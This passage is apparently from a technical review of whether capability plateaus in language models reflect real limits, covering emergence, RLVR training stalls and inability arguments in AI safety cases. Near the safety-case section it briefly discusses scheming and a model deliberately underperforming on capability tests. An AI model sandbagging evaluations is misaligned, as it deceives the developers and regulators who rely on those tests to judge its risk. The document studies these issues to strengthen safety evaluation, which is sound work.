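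More precise measurements can help if the curve is not completely flat before the break. Caballero and colleagues tested their formula on sparse parity, where the loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred steps. They averaged more than 100 runs at each point and predicted the later drop accurately. But even with simulated, noise-free data, predictions past a break were accurate only when some of the fitted points were close enough to it.

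### Is emergence an artefact of the metric?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lacked it and larger ones had it. Many people took the sudden jumps in performance as evidence that nobody could forecast such abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps often came from all-or-nothing scoring, such as exact-match accuracy. They plotted the same abilities with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, but accepted that some jumps might be real, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts.

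Later work found jumps that remained with continuous measures. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that abilities appear when pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer and still saw a sudden improvement on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

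Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run, where differences between models can't be the cause. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten versions of each of five small Pythia models. Abilities appeared sharply when a model learned the attention patterns that the task needed, and the timing varied with the seed. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Researchers still can't say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

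Neither side's position supports reading a flat score as a ceiling. If the metric is too coarse to register progress, a finer one should reveal it. If the jump is real, even a flat continuous measure is little help in predicting what a slightly better model will do.

### Forecasting a break by fine-tuning

In 2024, Snell and colleagues found a way to get information from models that still perform at chance on a task. When they fine-tuned the models on examples of the task, improvement began at a higher pretraining loss, that is, in weaker models. More examples moved this starting point further. This let them measure how the starting point moved with the number of examples and extrapolate back to a model that sees only the few examples in its prompt.

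Their "emergence law" for the loss at which improvement begins after fine-tuning on $D$ examples is

$$L^{*}(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

They put this into the formula for a breakthrough task and fitted all the constants together. To predict the break without fine-tuning, they set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models. Without fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model remained at or near chance on all four test tasks, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to improve before the end of their training. From saved versions of the smallest model alone, the emergence law predicted the break to within 0.1 units of loss on every task. Snell and colleagues then removed the best of these saved versions to see how early they could have made a successful prediction.

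| Task | How much more compute the first successful model needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

This is a short range. Snell and colleagues compare it with OpenAI's forecasts, which reached 1,000 times ahead for tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

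They also made a forecast they could not check. Meta's three LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a set of difficult programming tasks. They used the emergence law to predict a break at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest of the three models has 70 billion. The forecast holds only if larger models were trained on the same data, which contained relatively little code. In another test, two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text began to improve on MMLU at different losses, so even the position of the break depends on the training data.

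The method assumes that fine-tuned models follow the same kind of curve as prompted ones. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the break. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pretraining would bring, or reveal an ability that the model already has. The method may also work less well for tasks that combine many skills, or for models with a very different architecture.

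Good performance on new questions after fine-tuning also rules out a capacity limit at that model size. A small gain is less informative, because the model may only have learned which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

### Later forecasting methods

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when an ability would appear in individual runs of small models by watching for an internal pattern that normally forms first. Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on two new setups. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of one setup and 9 of 10 runs of the other.

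Howe also tested whether the rule could give false alarms. In one artificial language, the early pattern was useful in itself, so it formed even in runs that could not develop the full ability. A rule based on that pattern alone gave a false alarm in all ten of these runs. A stricter rule, which also required other parts of the mechanism, gave none. This provides better evidence than testing a progress measure only on runs that succeed, but the stricter rule requires knowing the mechanism, which researchers don't know for most abilities of large models.

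In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on other models' training records to forecast a model's accuracy. Given the first 20% of a run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Standard S-shaped curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true later loss values. The curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar models. The network's forecasts stop at the end of each run, so they don't show what longer training would achieve.

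*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a boundary near the top of the scores that models have reached at each level of pretraining compute. Models with similar compute can score very differently because of what developers do after pretraining. A boundary based on the best results accounts for this better than an average does, but it reflects only what developers have achieved so far, and better methods could exceed it.

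### A published ceiling

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, October 2025) reported a ceiling on mathematics questions from MMLU. The study tested seven models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and five Pythia models. Accuracy stayed between 19.2% and 20.4% while loss fell by 31%. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31% over the same range of sizes. Marín suggested at one point that the architecture causes the limit, because both families showed it, but later left open whether the cause is architecture or training.

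The reported level cannot be a capacity limit. Each question has four options, so at least one letter must be the correct answer to at least a quarter of the questions. A model that always chose that letter would score at least 25%, and any of these models could represent such a simple rule.

The scores are also suspiciously similar. The study used 250 questions, so 19.2% and 20.4% correspond to 48 and 51 correct answers. If the models had been guessing independently, their scores would probably have differed by more than ten answers. Most likely, they gave nearly the same answers, perhaps by choosing the same letter almost every time. Marín also suspects a systematic bias. Answer format had a comparable effect on MMLU scores in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

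In another experiment in the same study, two of the OPT models scored much higher on MMLU, at 50.0% and 43.8%, before Marín swapped attention patterns between them. These figures match 8 and 7 correct answers out of 16, so the sample may have been tiny. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling of 20%, and Marín does not explain the difference.

Other models of the same general type have done better on MMLU as a whole. Like OPT and Pythia, OpenLLaMA is a decoder-only transformer, which predicts each token from the ones before it. Snell and colleagues found that its 7-billion-parameter model rose above chance, although it has less than a quarter as many parameters as the largest OPT model. The 3-billion-parameter model also did so after fine-tuning. Lourie and colleagues found that MMLU scores tended to rise as loss fell in both collections of models they compared.

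These results rule out a general ceiling on MMLU for decoder-only models of this size, but the gains could have come from subjects other than mathematics. To find out whether OPT itself lacks the capacity, researchers could fine-tune it on mathematics questions and test it on new ones, with the answer options shuffled so that favouring one letter would not help.

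## Is the ceiling reached in reinforcement learning a limit of the model?

Most current language models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. They practise on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or code with tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Performance often levels off in these runs too, and researchers disagree about why. Some believe the base model, from which training starts, sets a limit that RLVR can't pass. Others have seen models learn to solve problems that the base model never solved.

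### Why training stalls when every attempt fails

In GRPO and other group-based methods, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. If attempt $i$ out of $G$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and one of eight attempts passes, subtracting the group's mean reward gives the pass an advantage of 7/8 and each failure −1/8. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes no gradient. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) calls this the zero-reward barrier.

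The barrier doesn't depend on what the network could represent. It isn't quite absolute, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. But if each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success and each training step uses 768 attempts, the first success will take about 1.3 million steps on average, so in practice the training recipe has to change.

Progress is also slow after the first successes. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number sets the probability $p$ of a correct answer, through the usual S-shaped function. Following the average slope of the reward then gives

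$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

While $p$ is small, this is almost the same as the equation $dw/dt = w^2$ from the idealized network for sparse parity. A model that starts with a 0.1% chance of success therefore takes about ten times as long to begin improving quickly as one that starts with 1%.

### Does the base model set the limit?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RL-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each sample, its expected pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

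The trained models did better at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at $k=128$. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Both can happen together if training improves the model's performance on some problems at the expense of others. Suppose a base model solves half of a set of problems 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

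| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. They read a sample of the base model's rare successes and found that most contained valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. The base model also gave the trained model's answers a high probability, although this test covered only two problems. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model's abilities limit the trained model's reasoning.

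This bound is not a capacity limit in the sense used here. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every $k$ they tried, so the base model's architecture could support abilities that RLVR had not produced. The researchers limit their claim to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change the result.

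### Replies from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and $1-(7/8)^{256}$ is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, and the model may then stop solving other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

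Chen and colleagues report that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. Chance could account for part of this. A model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and might then succeed in the next 256 attempts without having improved. Sampling the base model another 256 times on the same problems would show how often this happens.

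Their other experiment avoids the difficulty. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Their method can learn from such problems because each wrong answer gets a reward of −1, which makes that answer less likely as long as the method does not subtract the group's average reward. The same algorithm can therefore widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves, depending on which problems it trains on.

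Whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers pass@1024 also depends on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Its pass@1024 fell on some mathematics benchmarks but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. On a set of programming problems, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus code changed pass@1024 in opposite directions.

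They also compared the strategies in the two models' answers. Of 3,840 answers from the trained model, 12.7% used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases. Cheng and colleagues also prove that pass@k can rise or fall just because a model changes how often it uses its existing strategies, so a change in pass@k does not show whether the model has learned something new.

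Chess allows a closer look because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained chess models through the same stages as a language model. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A move with a probability just under 5% would appear at least once in 16 attempts more than half the time, so many of these moves were unlikely rather than absent.

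Some recent work still supports a limit set by the base model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted errors in written reasoning and trained probes to detect them from a model's internal state. The probes did about equally well at all 13 points tested during training, which they take as evidence that the model's understanding did not change. But pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and probes for one kind of knowledge can easily miss a change elsewhere.

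Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for both sets of results. They pretrained a small image classifier on data in which some classes were much rarer than others, then trained it with GRPO. Coverage, measured by pass@k, shrank when reinforcement learning started from the pretrained weights but not when it started from random ones. The architecture therefore did not cause the loss. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes. Training on those classes improved coverage at first, then reduced it as the network forgot the common ones.

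Nguyen and colleagues suggest that language models behave similarly. RLVR changes their internal features very little, so they improve first on problems that suit their existing features. Forgetting can outweigh the gains on hard problems when the base model is already strong, but a weak base model has less to forget.

The balance may also change during a run. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that pass@1024 in a trillion-parameter model rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising, a pattern that a single comparison at the end would miss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also counting the problems that the base model solved but the trained model does not, since an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

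### A run that looked hopeless for 450 steps

The clearest evidence against a strict limit comes from tasks at which the base model appears never to succeed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these factories, so models could not have seen solutions in it during pretraining. A program can do little more than remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot along different routes.

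Their main experiment used a family of problems called HAS, in which the factory must accept only tapes containing a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each. It failed all 12,800 attempts on the 100 test problems, so its average success rate there was probably below about 1 in 4,000.

Sun and colleagues first tried ordinary GRPO, which rewarded a program only if it passed every test. Training made no progress. They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This helped at first, because a program that passes six tests out of ten gets a higher reward than one that passes five. But the reward levelled off after about 100 steps, and almost no programs passed every test.

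What worked was to use the second reward as a warm-up and then switch back to the first.

| Stage | Reward | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0% at pass@128 |
| Warm-up, about 100 steps | Share of tests passed | Below 1% |
| Next 450 steps or so | All tests or nothing | Below 1% |
| Rest of the run | All tests or nothing | Abrupt rise to nearly 100% |

An evaluator who stopped the run 400 steps after the switch would have used about a day and a half of computing on 16 high-end GPUs. By then, the base model had failed every problem 128 times, ordinary GRPO had not worked, partial credit had stopped helping, and the success rate was still below 1%. The evaluator would probably have reported that a model of this size could not learn the task, but in the actual run the same model began to master it about 50 steps later.

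A more detailed record might have prompted the evaluator to wait. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, about four of them would pass, which is enough to learn from. A tenfold rise from 0.05% to 0.5% looks flat on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%, but counting successes or plotting their rate on a logarithmic scale would make it visible.

The final model's success proves that the architecture had the capacity. Ordinary GRPO therefore failed because learning was incomplete, which for practical purposes was a limit of the training recipe. The long plateau after the warm-up was slow learning. When training raises a success rate from less than 1 in 4,000 to nearly 100%, it makes little practical difference whether the ability was new or extremely rare. Someone who believes that the base model sets the limit could still argue that it might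 have solved a problem given 10,000 attempts.

Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, on another type of Manufactoria problem, and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their published settings list only one seed, so the length of the plateau might vary from run to run.

The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where the share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed them all. Sun and colleagues say success depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the task, but this failure doesn't show which was responsible.

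An experiment with HAS shows how much the choice of training recipe can matter. The researchers trained the model on basic problems, then on one of two about equally difficult intermediate families, and finally on HAS, instead of giving partial credit. The model learned HAS almost perfectly after training on the family that also involved matching patterns, but did not get past a low success rate after training on the one that involved treating colours as binary numbers.

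### When extra feedback doesn't help

Partial credit overcame the barrier in DELTA because a program can pass some tests without passing all of them. Many other kinds of detailed feedback work only if the model sometimes reaches the right answer. Prakash and Buvanesh tested several of these on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to find a route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the graph had ten branches of ten points each.

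The model never solved the hard version, either before training or during training with ordinary rewards. Three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed. Two score each step of reasoning by whether it makes later success more likely, which they estimate by completing the answer several times from that point. When every completion fails, every step gets the same score. The third trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts, but the model ended up repeating the same characters.

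The model also failed to learn from a non-zero signal. For one of the step-scoring methods, the researchers used stronger models to complete the answers, which gave about half of the steps useful scores. They suspect that scores based on the stronger models' completions did not suit the way the weaker model works.

The only change that worked was adding easier problems, without altering the algorithm. When half of the training problems had five branches of five points, the model learned the hard version too, but the easier problems had to require the right skill.

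| Easier problems added | What happened on the hard version |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five points | The model learned it |
| Two branches of five points | No success. The model often tried only two branches |
| Five branches of two points | No success. The model looked up the answer without searching |
| All three kinds together | The model learned it |

In the two failed mixtures, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model was solving nearly all the easy problems and none of the hard ones. Separating the score by difficulty would show this immediately, whereas the average alone could easily be misread as a ceiling of 50%.

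### How long should the plateau last?

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculated how the mix of easy and hard problems affects the length of a plateau. Their theorem concerns a simplified one-layer transformer that tracks an object through a chain of changes, much as in the shuffling task. The model can already apply a single change, but it has to learn which change to apply at each step, and it earns a reward only if the final state is right.

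Without easier examples, the gradient for a long chain starts out exponentially small in the chain's length. The same model can learn long chains if it trains on the correct intermediate states instead, so the difficulty comes from the reward, not the architecture.

If training mixes chains of different lengths, the model masters the short ones first. Let $R$ be the ratio between one length and the next, $L_{\max}$ the longest length, $\eta$ the learning rate and $d$ the number of possible states. The constant $c$ sets roughly how long a chain the model can learn without easier examples. When $R$ is large, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is about

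$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,c-1},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. When $R$ is a moderate constant, such as 2, the wait is at most about

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,\left(1-\frac{c}{c+R}\right)c-1}.$$

For example, when $c=4$ and $R=2$, the power of $d$ falls from 3 to 1/3, so doubling the number of states multiplies this factor by 8 in the first case and by only about 1.3 in the second. In both cases, once the success rate on a new length reaches 1%, it rises to 99% comparatively quickly.

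During the wait, training on shorter chains keeps improving the model's attention even though its success rate on them is already nearly perfect. Its success rate on longer chains rises only once attention is accurate enough to get every step right. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments on multiplication. Progress was steady when training included a gradual range of number lengths, but when there were large gaps between lengths, the model went long periods without improving on the longer numbers, and in some runs it never did.

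An evaluator can't use the theorem to predict when a particular run will start improving rapidly, because it describes an idealized model with a very large number of states. It does suggest adding problems of intermediate difficulty before concluding that a model can't learn the hard ones.

### A formula with a built-in ceiling

When a model succeeds often enough to learn steadily, researchers can fit a curve to its progress. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with computing time. They describe the success rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

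$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, and $A$ is the success rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B=1$, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times $C_{\text{mid}}$, and with $B=2$ it takes three times.

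Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they had tested into a recipe called ScaleRL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run. When they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the results stayed close to the prediction. From three separate ScaleRL runs, they estimated an error margin of about 0.02 for $A$.

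The asymptote nevertheless depends on the training recipe, including its numerical precision. In large-scale reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another calculates the updates. Rounding makes the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the updates depend on the ratio between those probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer to reduce these differences, the fitted asymptote rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

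Someone who had fitted only the first run might have concluded that the model could never solve more than 52% of such problems. A later test makes a capacity limit even less likely. In the full ScaleRL recipe, going back to the lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The rounding errors did harm mainly in combination with other parts of the earlier recipe. The exact size of the gap between the two asymptotes is uncertain, because both are extrapolations and Khatri and colleagues ran many of their early comparisons for only about 4,000 GPU-hours.

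Other changes raised the asymptote, including a different loss function, larger batches, longer answers and a larger model. The loss function and batch size affect only training. Longer answers and a larger model also allow more computation on each problem, so those gains could come from added capacity, better learning or both.

Even an accurate value of $A$ would give little information about problems that the model never solves. ScaleRL leaves out any problem for which all the attempts in a group fail, since those attempts have zero advantage. The model can improve on those problems only through what it learns from other problems. $A$ is also an average success rate for single attempts, so a model with an asymptote of 0.61 might solve many more problems given hundreds of attempts at each.

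### How far can the fitted curve be trusted?

As with pretraining loss, the data barely constrain the asymptote until the curve starts to level off. The table compares two sigmoids that start from a success rate of 0.30, with compute measured in thousands of GPU-hours. The first has $B=1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=4$, and the second has $B=0.86$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=8.5$.

| Compute | Asymptote 0.61 | Asymptote 0.75 |
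|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| 2 | 0.403 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 8 | 0.507 | 0.519 |
| 40 | 0.582 | 0.656 |

Researchers who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours could not tell these two curves apart. Their predictions for performance at 8,000 hours differ by at most about one percentage point, although their asymptotes differ by 14 points. A curve's successful prediction at twice the compute is therefore weak evidence that its asymptote is right.

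Shen and colleagues met this problem in their chess experiments. They warn that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably without runs long enough to reach it. Most of their runs were too short, so they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute, which has no ceiling. They had enough data to fit the sigmoid properly only for their models with 20 million parameters.

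Cheng and colleagues tested both formulas on two runs of the same 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted the formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute. Within the fitted range, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. Predictions for the later steps were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning.

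The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, with no sign of the levelling off that the sigmoid predicted. The run trained on mathematics and code began to level off, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better. Both runs started from the same weights and differed only in their training data, so whether there appeared to be a ceiling within this range depended on the training data.

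## Can a stalled capability support a safety case about future models?

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it can't do some dangerous thing. Their evidence is usually that the model scores near zero on the relevant tests and that more training hasn't helped. A stall like this can support a claim about the current model, but it is weaker evidence about what other people could train that model to do, and weaker still about later models.

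### The inability argument, premise by premise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Six industries in the UK use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI. There, a developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe during the period the case covers, called the deployment window, is below some limit such as 0.1%.

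The simplest way to do this is an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Clymer and colleagues compare it to trusting a robber not to steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. The argument has six premises:

1. A red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, has worked out how users or the system itself could cause the harm.
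2. The red team has designed safe proxy tasks, and a system that fails them could not carry out those plans. For biological weapons, a proxy might be answering questions about how to develop one.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them, for example on demonstrations by people.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during the deployment window.
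6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous strategies, compared with real users and with the system itself.

A stall is direct evidence only that the system fails the proxy tasks. Fine-tuning could still fail to bring out hidden ability, and Clymer and colleagues list several ways this could happen. The optimization may go wrong, the examples may be too few or too alike, or they may demonstrate a method that doesn't suit the model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the last problem. A model might be best at solving physics problems by writing a simulation, and fine-tuning it on exact derivations would then hide its full ability.

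Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct examples, as the best available test. They give less weight to a failure of reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen successes the model already produces. But supervised training can also fail to teach an ability the model could learn, as it did in Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiments when the examples contained only questions and answers.

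### The premise about the future

The premise that the system will stay incapable is the hardest to support with evidence from a stall, because it concerns training that hasn't happened yet. Clymer and colleagues give two examples of how it could fail. A model that keeps learning from its users might, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, infer weapon-making steps it didn't know before. Anyone with a model's weights can also train it on data chosen to produce the dangerous ability.

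People can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it tools, letting it write longer reasoning, or building scaffolding, which is software that organizes the model's work into steps. Developers call these improvements post-training gains, and a red team is unlikely to find the best ones before release.

Clymer and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers can monitor the model's abilities after release, but this helps only if they still control the weights and can withdraw the model. They can also forecast abilities from the amount of computing used in training, or demonstrate a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task.

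A model can complete most steps of a long attack and still almost never finish it, so a score of zero on the full task does not establish a safety margin. Testing the steps separately would show how close the model is to completing the attack. Even a margin on the separate steps can disappear quickly if the model learns abruptly, as one did in the DELTA programming experiment.

### How safety case templates handle later change

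*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed inability argument for hacking. One claim in the template is that the model can't raise a person without technical skills to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. To support this claim, a developer tests the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find hidden text. The pass mark is based on how people at each skill level do on the same challenges.

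In their template, Goemans and colleagues rely on procedures for monitoring how people use the model, revising the safety case when circumstances change, and taking the model offline in an emergency. The template contains no separate claim that the model will remain incapable. They point out that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer cannot withdraw an openly released model because people will have copied it, so the original safety case has to anticipate much more.

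Goemans and colleagues also rely on a plateau in their advice on testing, which is that evaluators should keep improving prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning until further effort brings diminishing returns. This is a sensible stopping rule, but the scores level off at what these evaluators could achieve with the methods they tried. Goemans and colleagues recognize that fine-tuning may fail to converge, and that a government might have better training data, such as a private database of software flaws. They recommend setting the pass mark low enough to allow for some improvement. To choose how low, a developer needs some idea of how much the score could rise with better methods or data.

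Balesni and colleagues consider scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They recommend testing models at regular intervals of general capability. If a new model is much more capable than the last one tested, developers should train and test models of intermediate capability. Because a model might deliberately underperform, they treat an unexpected plateau in a larger model as a reason for caution.

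### Can understanding a model show that it is incapable?

In a footnote, Balesni and colleagues mention a different kind of inability argument, based on knowing how the system works. Their example is that GPT-2 cannot process audio, which we can tell from its architecture and training data.

The example is convincing for GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, but less convincing as a claim about what someone could train GPT-2 to do. Its tokens can represent any sequence of bytes, including a sound file. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which is about an eighth of a second of telephone-quality audio (8,000 one-byte samples per second) if each token carries one sample. A compressed format would fit more, and further training might teach the model to use it. The architecture limits the length of the input, but the lack of audio in the training data is a limit of the training recipe. Balesni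 and colleagues add that a highly autonomous system might obtain missing tools for itself, such as a program that turns speech into text.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the arguments found in them. It distinguishes control arguments, in which something outside the model restricts it, from intrinsic arguments, in which the model's own properties limit the harm. Its example of an intrinsic argument starts with the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", then cites training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

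That evidence doesn't support the claim, because a model that refuses to explain something may still know it, and further training can remove the refusal. A claim that holds however people modify the model would need a limit that survives every modification. Lee and colleagues classify intrinsic arguments as deductive, but much of the evidence they recommend for them, such as red-team tests, records what happened when people tried. They also found that at most a tenth of the studies connected safety claims to monitoring after release, which is how a developer would learn that a model had gained an ability it once lacked.

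### Three claims, three standards of evidence

People may use the same stall to argue that this model can't do the task now, that nobody can train it to, or that its successors won't be able to either. The table shows how well the stall supports each claim, depending on what caused it.

| Claim | Slow learning | Recipe limit | Capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model cannot do it now | Can be true | Can be true | True |
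| This model cannot be trained to do it | False, if someone can afford to continue | False, if someone finds a better recipe | True, unless someone also changes the architecture |
| Its successors will not do it | Likely to fail | Likely to fail | Likely to fail if they have more of what was missing |

The cause of a stall hardly matters to the claim that the current model cannot do a task, because that claim is about fixed weights. A faulty test or weak elicitation would undermine the claim, so the evidence should come from tests that allow at least as many attempts, tools and written steps as real users will have. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a short test will probably miss it, but users who make 10,000 attempts in total would see about ten successes.

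A developer can claim without qualification that a model cannot be trained to do a task only if the model has reached a capacity limit. Even then, the claim has to define what counts as the same model, because someone with the weights can add layers, attach an adapter or connect the model to a database. If the cause is slow learning or a recipe limit, the developer can claim only that nobody with a certain budget will succeed by a certain date. Evidence for that claim should include long runs and very different recipes, especially the kinds of help that have ended other stalls, such as intermediate steps and easier problems.

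A safety case may claim that a model's successors will also lack the capability. Even a proof about the present model may not support that claim, because a successor may differ in size, data and training all at once. The best evidence would be a limit that comes from the task itself, like the shortage of data in Qian and Wang's quantum experiments. Without such a limit, a developer can only forecast what successors will be unable to do, and has to test each one before relying on the forecast.

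### A worked example: $100,000 and twelve months

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that fails all 50 proxy tasks for some dangerous skill. The developer claims that no group spending up to $100,000 on computing within twelve months of release will train the model to pass half of the tasks. At $2 per GPU-hour, an attacker could buy 50,000 GPU-hours with that budget.

The developer tries four fine-tuning recipes with five seeds each and gives every run 2,000 GPU-hours. All 20 runs plateau without passing any task. Together they use 40,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the attacker could use, so the claim may seem well supported.

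But an attacker could spend the whole budget on one run, 25 times as long as any of the developer's. If slow learning caused the stall, the tests rule out success only within the first 2,000 hours. The attacker could instead use one recipe for 25 runs, each as long as the developer's. If that recipe works 10% of the time, the developer had a 59% chance of seeing five failures, while the attacker has a 93% chance of at least one success.

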